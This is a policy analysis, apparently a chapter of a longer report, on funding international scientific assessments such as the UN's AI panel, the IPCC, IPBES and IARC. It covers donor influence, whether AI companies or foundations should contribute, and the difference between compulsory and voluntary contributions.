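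The fund had raised little more by the time the Panel started work. Its total commitments were still $8.6 million in March 2026, so new pledges in the first three months of the year cannot have exceeded about $70,000. Spain's €3 million, more than twice what the fund raised in 2025, must have reached ODET by another route, so the fund's limits on earmarking did not apply to it.

The Panel's list of donors is another sign that its money was not fully pooled. The Panel thanked four donors but not the Gates Foundation, the fund's largest donor. If the money had been pooled, nobody could have told whose contributions the Panel was spending, and it would have had to thank all of the fund's donors or none. The secretariat evidently could tell, so the four donors either paid outside the fund or restricted their contributions to AI governance.

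### Who controls the money and the staff?

The rules that limit donors' influence leave ODET with a great deal of power. It chairs the committee that allocates the fund's money and has the final say in a dispute. It also houses the fund's secretariat, which reviews proposals before the committee sees them. By the end of 2025, ODET had received $1.76 million from the fund, or 31 per cent of all transfers. The three bodies that vote on the committee had together received half of all transfers.

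The same people also run the Panel's secretariat. Amandeep Singh Gill, the head of ODET, coordinates it and chairs the fund's steering committee. Two of the three contacts listed in the fund's annual report also work for the secretariat, one of them on fundraising and logistics. This is a sensible way for a small office to save effort, but no member of the Panel sits on the fund's steering committee, so the Panel depends on ODET to find and approve the money for another in-person meeting.

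Governments had tried to avoid this arrangement. Oweke, who took part in the negotiations, writes that governments were unwilling to have ODET support the Panel and wanted to draw on a wider range of UN bodies. They also wanted to limit the UN's role to administration and logistics. One reason was that UN bodies compete for shrinking donations, which leads them to fight over mandates and lobby governments against each other.

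The governments got part of what they wanted. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed 21 people in its secretariat. Nine, including Gill, work for ODET, and three from the UN University help with editing and drafting. The other nine are rapporteurs from five other parts of the UN, including UNESCO, the human rights office and the International Telecommunication Union. The rapporteurs' employers presumably pay their salaries, so they are the most visible example of the "existing resources" in paragraph 10. But the coordinator and everyone who works on fundraising come from ODET.

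Tucker and colleagues object that ODET has a policy mandate, and they want a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat. ODET's activities support their point. The fund it chairs lists advocacy and policy development among its methods, and the Valencia division was set to research AI standards. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, told the Assembly in June that the members had discussed a brief on how well existing AI governance instruments work. If they write it, they could be judging standards that ODET's staff helped develop.

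The critics added that the missing donor information is not evidence of capture. They also found it awkward that a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries gets its money from three high-income governments and a foundation with roots in the technology industry. This is hard to avoid, because most governments that can spare money for a scientific panel are rich. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, disclosed that it had itself received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

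They want donors to pool their contributions and the Panel to be separate from ODET. These remedies conflict because ODET runs the UN's existing pooled fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund, which bars earmarking for single projects. If every donor to the Panel switched to that fund, the donors would lose influence and ODET would gain it. The remedies would work together only if someone else controlled the pool.

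The UN answers concerns about financial dependence mainly by saying that it does not review or approve the Panel's findings. It also says the secretariat provides substantive support only when the Panel asks for it. The three drafting staff report to the Panel on the content and language of the text and to the UN University on administrative matters. Panel members have also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

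The members' own procedure adds some protection against donor influence. Before publication, each member could read the whole report and record an objection to any statement, but nobody could veto what the majority wanted. A donor that had won over one member would therefore have gained a recorded objection at most. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had also strictly limited who could attend its meetings or see its documents, and had given its support staff "clear and limited roles".

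These answers are fairly convincing about the text, but incomplete. The rule about reporting to the Panel covers three of the 21 people in the secretariat and does not mention the nine rapporteurs, whose employers include UN bodies with their own AI programmes. At the June briefing, the British delegate asked how Panel members and non-members had divided the drafting. Ressa said that the drafting was collective and that any member could challenge the wording, but neither co-chair explained what the staff had written.

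The UN's assurances also have little bearing on participation or timing. If ODET can decide whether the authors meet in person, it can affect a report without editing it. There is no sign that it has used this power against the Panel, and it has good reason not to, because a successful Panel helps ODET attract donors.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to private donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties would not show that the donors shaped the report, but the accusation that they did is harder to dismiss while the amounts and conditions of the Panel's funding remain unpublished.

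### The money and the 2027 review

The Panel does not have a permanent mandate. Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the Assembly may decide the Panel's future during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, as part of a wider review of the Global Digital Compact. The members' three-year terms run until early 2029, so the Assembly could change or end the Panel's mandate while they are still in office. The paragraph does not require a decision or specify what happens if governments cannot agree.

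Some of this support could run out by the end of 2028. Spain's agreement provided for two years of help to the secretariats, which would end in about May 2027, the same month the Panel is due to present its first full annual report in New York. The Digital Cooperation Fund is due to finish its projects by the end of 2028, unless its steering committee extends the fund.

The Panel therefore has to raise money for its second year before donors know whether it will have a fourth year. Some donors may wait for the review before committing. A government that wanted to weaken the Panel could also decline to pay, which would attract much less attention than a vote to close it. But the sums are small enough for one or two enthusiastic governments to make up for several reluctant ones, as Spain has already shown.

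The UN Secretary-General has called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, but the fund is meant to build skills and computing capacity in developing countries and would not pay for the Panel.

Publishing the amounts would be far easier than finding new donors. The Digital Cooperation Fund already discloses every contribution to the cent. ODET, which chairs the fund and coordinates the Panel's secretariat, could publish the same table for the Panel on the UN's website before the review begins, adding the conditions attached to each gift and an estimate of the borrowed staff's value.

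## Should foundations or AI companies help to pay?

Foundations already help to pay for the UN's work on AI, and supplied 81 per cent of the Digital Cooperation Fund's income in 2025. No AI company appears in the accounts of the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, among the UN Panel's four named donors, or in the UK's contracts for the International AI Safety Report. There seems to be no public record of an AI company paying for any other international assessment.

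The accounts may not always show where the money originally came from. The fund's second-largest donor, Global Impact, gave $1.18 million before 2025. An American charity of that name manages giving for companies and other donors, so if it is the same organisation, it may have been passing on someone else's money.

An AI company could easily afford an assessment, but it would have a direct stake in the findings. The UN's rules on private money are better at excluding disreputable donors than at excluding donors with something to gain.

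### How the UN would vet an AI company

The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Digital Cooperation Fund Terms of Reference* (2025) open the fund to companies and individuals as well as governments and non-profit organisations. If an AI company offered $1 million, the fund's secretariat would first assess the risk, using the UN's guidelines on cooperation with business. The steering committee would then have to approve the partnership. Finally, the UNDP office that keeps the accounts would use its own due diligence policy for private donors to decide whether to take the money.

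None of these reviewers is entirely disinterested. ODET, which has a large role in the first two steps, receives money from the fund. The last step is more independent, but the office responsible for it is part of UNDP, which had also received about $1 million by the end of 2025.

In its risk table, the fund rates only one of five risks as high, the damage to its reputation from accepting money from "sources not aligned with UN values". The proposed remedy is to vet "unknown prospective funders". Vetting would help with an obscure donor, but the big AI companies are already well known. A gift from one of them would be a problem because the company sells the products the UN Panel is assessing.

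A company whose gift passed the review would face the same limits on earmarking and voting as other donors, but it might still take part in the work. It could advise on a project, or join one as a partner if it brought its own resources. UN bodies can also pay companies to carry out parts of a project. The terms do not expressly stop one company from being a donor, a partner and a contractor at the same time.

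### A ceiling on private money

IPBES, the biodiversity panel, has the strictest rules of the three bodies in the table, set out in its *Financial procedures for the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services*. The IPCC's rules come from its own financial procedures, which it last revised in Kampala (IPCC, 2011).

| | Digital Cooperation Fund | IPCC | IPBES |
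|---|---|---|---|
| May companies and foundations give? | Yes, after a review | Not mentioned by name, but "other" contributions are allowed | Yes |
| Limit on private money | None | None | No more than public money in any two-year budget period |
| Earmarking | For a broad theme only | No general rule | Banned, with exceptions |
| Anonymous gifts | The accounts name donors | No rule, but the secretary reports contributions to members | Banned |

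IPBES bans earmarking but allows exceptions for activities that its member governments have already approved. The Bureau, a small elected group, can accept up to $300,000 from one donor for one activity. Anything larger needs the approval of all the member governments. Private donors therefore cannot pay IPBES to study a new topic of their choice, but they can speed up work on one approved topic while others wait.

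An earlier IPBES draft of the rules opened the fund to the same donors but had no ceiling on private money. The ceiling guarantees that governments and other public bodies supply at least half of the money, but it does not limit any single donor. If one company gave half of the budget and ten governments gave 5 per cent each, IPBES would comply with the rule, but its effective number of donors would be only 3.6.

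The ceiling could also make a cut in public funding worse. Suppose public and private donors each give IPBES $4 million, and governments then reduce their share to $3 million. IPBES could accept only $3 million from private donors, so it would lose $2 million in total. This would affect only a body close to the ceiling, but such a body probably turned to private donors because governments were already giving too little.

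The Digital Cooperation Fund would have broken this rule in 2025 if the rule had applied to that year alone. Foundations gave $1.15 million and governments only $270,417, so the fund would have had to refuse about $880,000. Since the fund began, private donors have given 46 per cent of its money, just below the ceiling.

IPBES has had to apply its rules on company money. Its first private-sector donor was the luxury goods firm Kering, which gave an undisclosed sum, according to Cuff, in *International biodiversity experts net first ever private sector donation*. Inter Press Service reported that UNEP lawyers lead a vetting process that can take up to a year. An IPBES official told the news agency that company money goes into the general trust fund and has no influence on the science. The long wait probably deters some companies that want to make small gifts and would have passed the vetting.

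### The IPCC's argument over outside money

The IPCC was short of money in 2017 and 2018, and contributions had been declining since 2008. Its member governments argued in those years about taking money from companies, and their positions are the best guide to how governments might react to an offer from an AI company.

In February 2017 the secretariat of the IPCC (2017) proposed a vetting policy adapted from UNEP's. A staff member would assess a company using a checklist of red, yellow and green questions. Red answers would rule it out, yellow ones would send the case to a partnership committee, and green ones would count in its favour. If there were no warnings and the money was for work within the IPCC's strategic plan, the secretary could accept it without asking governments.

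The draft sensibly treated a company's charitable foundation as part of the business sector, but its step on incoming cash did not mention independent foundations. It also gave "outreach and advocacy for achieving climate change objectives" as a reason to work with partners, although the IPCC is supposed to inform climate policy without prescribing it.

Governments disagreed about outside funding for the IPCC when they met in Mexico in March 2017. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28–31 March 2017* (2017), Sweden, Germany, Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted governments to remain the main source of money. Saudi Arabia, South Korea, the Bahamas and Zambia replied that outside donors need not harm the IPCC's neutrality, and Saudi Arabia wanted the door "wide open to all who want to do good". The governments referred the question to a task group.

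Governments then sent the group written comments, published in the IPCC's *Collated comments from members of the Ad Hoc Task Group* (2017). Sweden was "very disinclined" to take money for the core budget from anyone with a vested interest, especially companies. Germany wanted to exclude any business connected with the content of the reports, including renewable energy firms. Saudi Arabia would have excluded only companies the UN already avoided, such as arms and tobacco firms and those that broke rules on child labour or human rights. It would have given all other companies, presumably including oil companies, an equal chance to contribute.

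The German test fits an assessment better because it is based on whether a donor would gain from a particular finding. The Saudi test is based on whether the donor is respectable, and most AI companies would pass it. The German test would exclude all AI companies, along with the chip makers and cloud companies that supply them. It would also exclude companies that would gain from alarming findings, such as those selling AI safety tools, just as it excluded wind and solar firms.

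Saudi Arabia and France agreed that donors should not earmark private money. France also wanted the IPCC to look into crowdfunding. It calculated that $1 from one person in every thousand worldwide would raise $7.5 million a year. A body funded by millions of small donations would not depend on any one donor, but very few individuals have given to the IPCC so far.

In early 2018 the IPCC (2018) published a survey in which 22 governments ranked eight ways of raising money. Fifteen put larger voluntary contributions from governments first. No government ranked company money higher than third, and about half didn't rank it. Saudi Arabia listed only money from governments and international institutions. Foundations and research institutions did better, with Canada, Iran and Mexico ranking them second. Of the ten governments that clearly ranked both foundations and companies, seven preferred foundations,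 and the exceptions were Chad, Mongolia and Thailand.

By August 2018 the task group had still not recommended anything on private donors, and its co-chairs suggested paying an outside finance expert to study the options (IPCC, 2018). Other governments had by then replaced the American money, so the question was less urgent. Private funding did not become a main topic again when money next ran short. In its fundraising paper of March 2026, the IPCC appealed to member countries, suggesting that more of them contribute, that existing contributors pay more and that spending be cut.

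### Does a sponsor's money change conclusions?

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Across 29 of these papers, which covered 4,583 studies, sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the product 1.34 times as often as the others did (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). At that rate, if 60 out of 100 studies with other funding favoured a drug, about 80 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

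Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment, so careless methods did not explain the difference. Companies may have designed studies to favor their drugs, for example by testing them against weak competitors. They may also have sponsored drugs that were more likely to work. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less well, which better drugs would not explain.

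The effect should be weaker in an international assessment. A drug company often designs the trial it sponsors and controls the data, whereas a company that gave money to the Digital Cooperation Fund would not choose the UN Panel's questions or its authors. The UN Panel also has 40 members who can object to a sentence. But an assessment consists largely of judgements about how to word other people's findings, and wording is one of the things sponsored studies seem to get wrong.

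Studies of review articles are a closer match to science assessments. *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* (Hansen et al., 2019) found that medical reviews with financial conflicts of interest reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as other reviews. The confidence interval was wide (1.26 to 3.11 times as often), and the two groups' statistical results did not clearly differ.

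Barnes and Bero (1998) found a much larger gap in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*. Of the 31 reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 94 per cent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 13 per cent of the other 75 did. The tobacco industry was an extreme case, because its survival was at stake and it had decades of practice at disputing evidence.

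These findings are a good reason to keep company money away from the people who write an assessment. They apply less clearly to a company that pays for a secretariat's meeting rooms and plane tickets, because nobody seems to have compared assessments with and without that kind of support.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, is one of the few bodies that take industry money at arm's length. It typically gets half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from the motor industry, the same balance that IPBES sets as its limit. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of research that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The reanalysis confirmed the link, although car makers had good reason to want it disproved. This shows that industry-funded research can reach conclusions its funders don't want, though one success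 does not show that the arrangement always works.

Companies would still influence the evidence if an assessment refused their money, because AI companies carry out much of the research on their own most advanced models and an assessment has to use that research. If the pattern in medicine holds for AI, authors should check who funded the studies they cite at least as carefully as who funds their travel.

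### Are foundations safer?

Foundations have no product to sell, and some give money with few conditions. The International Panel on the Information Environment, which assesses research on how information spreads and what harms it, received $700,000 from the Ford Foundation for the three years to March 2027. The Ford Foundation's *General support for a new, global scientific panel* (2024) describes the grant as general support, so the panel should be free to spend it on salaries or rent as well as reports. At about $233,000 a year, the grant would pay for roughly one and a half of IPBES's technical support units.

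A foundation can fund a new panel before governments have agreed that it should exist. It can also stop funding it later, because foundations change their strategies and no voter or member state can hold them to a promise once a grant has ended. It is hard to judge from one grant how much the panel depends on Ford.

Some governments were cautious about foundations in 2017 too. The United Kingdom was open to philanthropists providing a small proportion of the IPCC's money, and Australia wanted to know how the IPCC would deal with their conflicts of interest. Foundations usually give because they care about a particular problem, such as malaria, online privacy or the risk of human extinction, and this also gives them a reason to prefer some topics to others. A foundation that pays for a workshop on its favourite subject influences the agenda in much the same way as a government that earmarks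 money.

Foundation money is harder to separate from industry money in assessments of AI, because some foundations' wealth comes from technology companies. The two foundations that gave to the Digital Cooperation Fund in 2025 were the Omidyar Network Fund and the Gates Foundation. Critics of the UN Panel have pointed to the Omidyar Network Fund's roots in eBay, but the Gates Foundation's wealth also comes partly from Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. These ties do not make the foundations agents of the industry, since founders often sell their shares and some fund critics of the companies that made them rich. But a body that refused money from Microsoft and accepted it from the Gates Foundation would have to explain why it treated them differently.

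Private money may also reduce the pressure on governments to contribute. Germany warned the IPCC's task group that some kinds of outside funding could cause "political damage" to the IPCC and to member countries that were unwilling to support it. Some governments told the group in 2018 that larger contributions from existing donors might discourage others from starting to give. A large foundation grant could have the same effect.

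A foundation is still a better private donor than an AI company, because an assessment's wording would rarely affect the foundation's finances. Foundation grants are most useful for starting a panel or paying for travel, where the assessment body can manage without a renewal. A foundation that provides most of the budget year after year creates the same dependence as a dominant government donor, with less public control.

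### Keeping companies out, or making them pay

Five members of the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups, want strong protection against corporate influence on the UN Panel. In a response to a UN survey, summarised in IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum’s Submission to the UN Survey*, they called for strict conflict-of-interest rules and the exclusion of "industry-backed stakeholders", but would still let the Panel consult companies. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* interprets this as a call to bar industry-backed people from Panel membership.

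The groups asked for a funding mechanism that stops contributors from influencing the Panel's mandate, agenda or decisions, and that pays for people from poorer regions to take part. This would not ban company donations, although a company would find it hard to meet the condition on influence. Sweden's position at the IPCC in 2017 was closer to a ban.

The case for refusing direct gifts from AI companies is strong because governments can afford to pay for assessments themselves. A company's gift would give critics an easy way to dismiss a report, even if the company had asked for nothing in return. Readers would suspect the donor's influence if the report played down a risk, and if it played one up, they might suspect the donor of wanting rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

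The opposite argument is that AI companies profit from the technology and so, in fairness, should pay to find out what harm it does, as polluters pay for pollution. They have also shown that they can pool money for research. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in setting up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, several times the likely cost of an assessment.

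A levy would make companies pay without letting them choose the amount or the recipient. Britain has done this with gambling companies, which used to decide how much to donate towards research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. In April 2025 the government replaced these donations with a levy of between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of what companies keep after paying out winnings. A fifth of the proceeds goes to research through the national research funding agency, so the companies no longer choose which researchers to support.

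For AI assessments, the levy could be small. If ten companies shared the £1.4 million that an edition of the International AI Safety Report may cost, each would pay £140,000. They would have little leverage over the report, because they could not legally withhold the levy.

The harder problem is who would collect the money. The UN cannot tax companies, so a national government would have to raise the money and pass it on. Unless the law fixed how much went to the assessment, that government could withhold the money, and the assessment would depend on the government as much as before. The companies could instead agree to pay by a fixed formula, but any of them could drop out after a report it disliked.

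A levy in one country would also be a weak basis for funding an international report. Most of the largest AI companies are American or Chinese, and a levy collected by either country would leave an assessment dependent on one of the two governments with the most at stake in its findings. Britain or the European Union could instead charge these companies for the business they do there, just as Britain's gambling levy applies to foreign firms with a British licence. That would be easier to defend abroad, and an assessment needs so little money that a levy in even a small market could raise enough.

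## Do compulsory contributions make an assessment body more secure?

Compulsory contributions make an assessment body somewhat more secure, mainly because they bring in money from governments that would otherwise give almost nothing. They protect it much less against a large payer that decides not to pay. In the summer of 2026 the United Nations was weeks from running out of cash, largely because the United States owed it about $2 billion.

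China shows the benefit of compulsory contributions most clearly. It has to pay 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget and the same share of the climate convention's core budget, but it gave the IPCC's voluntary fund almost nothing in 2024. India has never paid into that fund, but it paid its UN dues of $35 million in February 2026.

### How to calculate a compulsory contribution

To work out their members' compulsory contributions, many UN bodies start from the scale that the General Assembly sets every three years. The current scale, in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), covers 2025 to 2027. The calculation begins with each state's gross national income, roughly what its residents earn in a year, averaged over three and six years so that one bad year has little effect.

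States with heavy debts get a deduction from the national income used to calculate their share. States whose income per person is below the world average get another, equal to 80 per cent of the gap. If a country's income per person is half the average, for example, 40 per cent of its national income doesn't count. The Assembly then sets a minimum share of 0.001 per cent of the budget and a maximum of 22 per cent, or 0.01 per cent for the least developed countries.

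Suppose a panel with an invented budget of $5 million a year used this scale. Spain's rate is 1.895 per cent, so it would owe:

$5,000,000 × 0.01895 = $94,750

The table gives the bills for a few other states, and what they would pay if the United States were not a member.

| State | UN rate | Share of $5 million | Share without the United States (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $1,100,000 | – |
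| China | 20.004% | $1,000,200 | $1,100,000 |
| Japan | 6.930% | $346,500 | $466,000 |
| Germany | 5.692% | $284,600 | $383,000 |
| Spain | 1.895% | $94,750 | $127,000 |
| Kenya | 0.037% | $1,850 | $2,500 |
| Ethiopia | 0.010% | $500 | $500 |
| Tuvalu | 0.001% | $50 | $50 |

The last column follows the method of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, which has 173 members. The method multiplies most members' UN rates by a common factor to bring the total back to 100 per cent, and keeps the 22 per cent ceiling. In the invented panel, China would reach the ceiling and most other states would pay about a third more. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), which the United States never joined, makes a similar adjustment, which raises Botswana's rate from 0.013 to 0.017 per cent.

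When a state leaves a body with compulsory contributions, the body can bill the remaining members for its share. A voluntary fund has no such way to replace a lost payer, as the IPCC found in 2025. But this method helps only when a state leaves. If a state stays and doesn't pay, it still owes its share, and the other members aren't billed for it.

The UN scale also leaves the UN dependent on a few large payers. All 193 members contribute, but the effective number of payers is 9.6, barely more than the IPCC's 8.7 in 2024.

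The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) spreads its costs much more evenly. IARC is part of the World Health Organization (WHO) but has its own members and budget. It reviews evidence on what causes cancer and also does its own research. IARC's *Assessed Contributions and Core Voluntary Contributions from Participating States in 2026–2027* (2026) explains that the agency's 29 members split 70 per cent of the regular budget equally and divide the rest according to wealth. The United States, China and Japan pay the most in 2026, but each pays only €1.68 million, or 6.6 per cent of the total. The effective number of payers is 25.8.

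Sharing contributions this evenly means larger bills for poorer members. Morocco owes IARC €620,603 for 2026, or 2.4 per cent of the total, although its rate on the UN scale is 0.059 per cent.

### The UN's cash crisis

In October 2025, delegates were discussing the risk that the UN would end the year with a cash deficit, according to the United Nations' *Speakers Suggest Delaying Credit Returns, Call Out United States’ Payment Defaults* (2025). Members still owed about $1.57 billion to the regular budget for 2025 and earlier years. The United Nations (2026) reported that by the end of April 2026, with the new year's bills added, the unpaid total had reached $2.8 billion and the UN had enough cash to last until mid-August.

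The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026) reported that the UN's two largest payers both owed it money in early July. China still owed about $430 million of its $635 million for the year. The United States, billed $767 million for 2026, had also built up about $2 billion in arrears. Only 119 of the 193 members had paid. The UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said he would make the September meeting of world leaders happen by "scrounging around and stopping other payments".

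One of the UN's own rules made the shortage worse. The UN had to credit any unspent part of its budget to its members, who could then pay less the next year. This applied even when the money was unspent because it had never arrived. For example, if members paid only $85 million of a $100 million budget, the UN could spend only $85 million and had to credit them with the other $15 million. The next year it could collect at most $85 million towards another $100 million budget, even if every member paid in full.

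On 30 June 2026 the UN General Assembly changed a rule that *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (Global Issues, 2026) called "Kafkaesque". For a four-year trial, the UN will return unspent funds only when it has the cash, according to Onmanorama (2026). This stops one year's missing payments from reducing the next year's income, but it doesn't make member states pay their contributions.

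In September the United States paid $725 million towards the UN regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, according to Arab News' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). It still owed the regular budget $1.312 billion, but it had paid enough to keep its vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state can lose that vote once its arrears reach two full years of contributions.

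The payment suggests that the obligation had some force, since the IPCC, which cannot require contributions, received nothing from the United States in 2025. The comparison overstates the strength of compulsory contributions, though, because governments value a vote in the General Assembly far more than a seat at the IPCC. The penalty is also weak, because under Article 19 a state can owe the UN almost two years' dues indefinitely and keep its vote. This encourages large debtors to pay just enough to stay below the limit.

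The money also came with conditions. When the Assembly set the scale, it urged members to pay "in full, on time and without imposing conditions", but a US official said in August that any payments would depend on continued reform of the UN. A government can therefore bargain with a compulsory contribution much as a donor can, although it still owes the money in the meantime.

By October the unpaid total had fallen to $1.46 billion, from $1.87 billion a year earlier, according to *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (The New Indian Express, 2026). India's delegate said that one member owed more than 90 per cent of it.

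### Three budgets compared

| | Latest budget | Largest payer | Unpaid contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | $3.45 billion for 2026 | United States, 22% | $1.46 billion in October 2026 |
| Climate convention, core budget | €81.5 million for 2026–2027 | United States, 22% | Late payments by the United States and China led to cancelled events |
| IARC, regular budget | €51.5 million for 2026–2027 | United States, China and Japan, 6.6% each | €10.2 million at the end of 2025 |

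The UN and IARC divide their costs very differently, but unpaid contributions came to about 42 per cent of a year's dues at both. Dividing costs evenly does not make members pay, though it limits the harm any one member can do by refusing.

The UN's scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation (UNSCEAR) is funded from the UN regular budget, so it does not have to look for donors, and it has no separate bill that the United States could refuse to pay. But its funding is only as secure as the UN's. The 2026 budget was $270 million smaller than the previous year's, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, and a committee cannot spend even an approved budget if the UN does not have the cash. It is unclear how much of the shortage has fallen on UNSCEAR.

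The climate convention has fared better so far. The United States did not attend the June 2025 meeting where governments agreed to raise the convention's core budget. *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget* (Abnett, 2025) reported that China's share would rise from 15 to 20 per cent because its economy had grown. At those shares, China will pay about €5.2 million of the €7.4 million increase. The formula produced the higher figure and China accepted it, so no one had to persuade China to make a larger voluntary contribution.

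Trump's announcement in January 2026 that the United States would leave the IPCC also included the climate convention. The American share of the convention's compulsory contributions is about €9 million a year, more than a fifth of the total. Bloomberg Philanthropies has promised to cover it but has no obligation to continue. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the other members can divide the American share among themselves, but until they agree to do so, the convention depends on a private foundation for that money.

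IARC had trouble collecting its fees before the American cuts. It collected 86 per cent of the year's fees in 2024 and 83 per cent in 2025. Its arrears grew from €6.5 million to €10.2 million over 2025, according to IARC's *Financial Report, Report of the External Auditor, and Financial Statements* (2026).

Iran and the United States owed most of that. IARC's *Status of Collection of Assessed Contributions and CVCA from Participating States* (2026) shows that by 20 February, Iran owed €4.2 million for earlier years and the United States €2.8 million. Iran joined in 2018 and had debts from every year since. India, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and Spain had each missed roughly a year's fee.

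On the same day, Iran gave notice that it was leaving. Its final bill was €5.4 million, including its fee for 2027. IARC's council expressed regret and said it hoped the withdrawal would be temporary. Austria's delegate said Austria could not accept any request for members to pay more as a result, according to IARC's *Minutes of the Second Meeting* (2026). Even if a formula gives each remaining member's share of a shortfall, the members still have to agree to pay it.

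The United States left WHO in January 2026, but in May its delegates were still taking part in IARC's council. IARC staff were worried about a "possible withdrawal". If the United States left IARC too, the agency would lose 6.6 per cent of its fee income, whereas the IPCC lost 27 per cent of its annual income in 2025. IARC had already abolished several senior scientific posts to save money.

Compulsory fees from IARC's 29 members cover only about half of its spending. Voluntary contributions, including research grants, paid for about 43 per cent in 2025, so IARC still has to compete for grants.

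IPBES and the new UN panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, which governments created in 2025, have no compulsory fees. Members that don't contribute build up no arrears, so these bodies' accounts can look healthier than IARC's even though their income is less certain. When the United States withdrew from IPBES in January 2026, IPBES had no scale for dividing the lost share among the remaining members, so it can only ask other governments to give more.

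The climate convention offers the fairest comparison between compulsory and voluntary contributions because it receives both. In 2024–2025 its compulsory core budget was fully funded, while its voluntary fund fell far short of its target. The same secretariat was asking the same governments for money, so the obligation to pay probably explains a good part of the difference. But governments may also have thought the core work mattered more than the extra projects.

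### Why WHO's members chose to pay more

When WHO began in 1948, compulsory membership fees provided all of its funding, according to The Sun Malaysia's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. By the start of this decade they made up only 16 per cent of its core budget, and donors gave most of the rest. Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* reported that members plan to raise the share to 50 per cent by 2030 to make the organisation less financially dependent. In May 2025 they approved a 20 per cent rise in fees, their second in a row.

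The United States gave WHO $1.3 billion for 2022–2023, most of it voluntary money for specific projects, The Sun Malaysia reported. After Trump announced that the United States would leave WHO, the organization cut its planned budget for 2026–2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and was still $1.7 billion short, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*.

The higher fees will not close that gap. They should bring in an extra $90 million a year, which over two years is about a tenth of it. By raising fees, WHO's members were protecting it against the next departure. If fees made up half of the core budget and each member paid at most 22 per cent of them, no fee would exceed 11 per cent of the core budget, whereas a donor's voluntary contribution has no such limit.

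WHO's member governments plan to cover half of its budget with compulsory fees by 2030, though they still have to approve each increase. The plan is good evidence that governments familiar with both compulsory and voluntary funding value compulsory fees. It is weaker evidence that such fees would have protected WHO, because a member that leaves stops paying both its fee and its voluntary contributions.

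### What compulsion costs

Compulsory contributions give every member a reason to hold the budget down, because each has to pay part of any increase. IARC has been planning for zero nominal growth, meaning its fees stay the same while prices and salaries rise. With a voluntary fund, a government that wants more work done can pay for it without first persuading reluctant members. Spain gave €3 million to the UN office that supports the UN Panel, more than 30 times its share of the hypothetical $5 million budget, though not all of Spain's money was for the Panel.

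Large payers can also use their contributions to change the rules on who pays what. In 2000 the UN General Assembly lowered the maximum share of its regular budget that one country can be charged from 25 to 22 per cent, after the US Congress had made paying off American arrears conditional on a smaller share. A donor to the IPCC can threaten to withdraw, but it cannot change what other countries owe, because contributions to the IPCC are voluntary.

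IARC gave its largest payers a more direct role in May 2026 by creating a committee to advise on its budget. The United States, China and Japan are among the committee's seven national members. Its duties include reviewing which states have not paid, so the United States may help review its own debt.

Under IARC's statute, a member loses its council vote once its arrears reach a full year's contribution. The United States had passed that limit in February. Unless it paid in the spring, it had no right to vote when IARC gave it a seat on the budget committee.

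IARC's members have been reluctant to punish late payers. IARC (2026) reported that the working group that proposed the committee was uneasy about financial penalties and preferred incentives and openness. The council instead changed how IARC plans its budget. Under IARC's *Introduction of a General Reserve Mechanism for Long-Term Arrears* (2026), if a state owes at least two years' fees, its next contributions go into a separate budget line, and IARC cannot spend them until they arrive. If the United States paid nothing in 2026, it would probably reach that threshold in time for the 2028–2029 budget.

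This is sensible accounting, and it should prevent IARC from relying on money that never arrives to hire people. It also means IARC will treat compulsory contributions from the members with the worst payment records as if they were voluntary.

Changes to compulsory contributions can also take many months to negotiate, which is too long for a young assessment body that needs to book a meeting for the spring. IARC's method for dividing its fees dates from 1976, and a working group spent a year on changes that existing members will first see in their bills for 2028. Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025) reported in October 2025 that Guterres had proposed suspending credits when the UN was short of cash. The General Assembly did not change the rule until the end of the following June, although every member could see the problem.

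High fees can also keep states out. The IPCC charges nothing and has 195 members, while IARC has 29. Several countries told IARC they were willing to join if they could pay less, so in May it created a cheaper class for small and poor economies. Members in this class would pay roughly €310,000 a year at 2026 prices. Kenya would qualify, assuming WHO's scale gives it about the same rate as the UN's 0.037 per cent, but it would pay far more than that share of IARC's fees, which would be less than €10,000.

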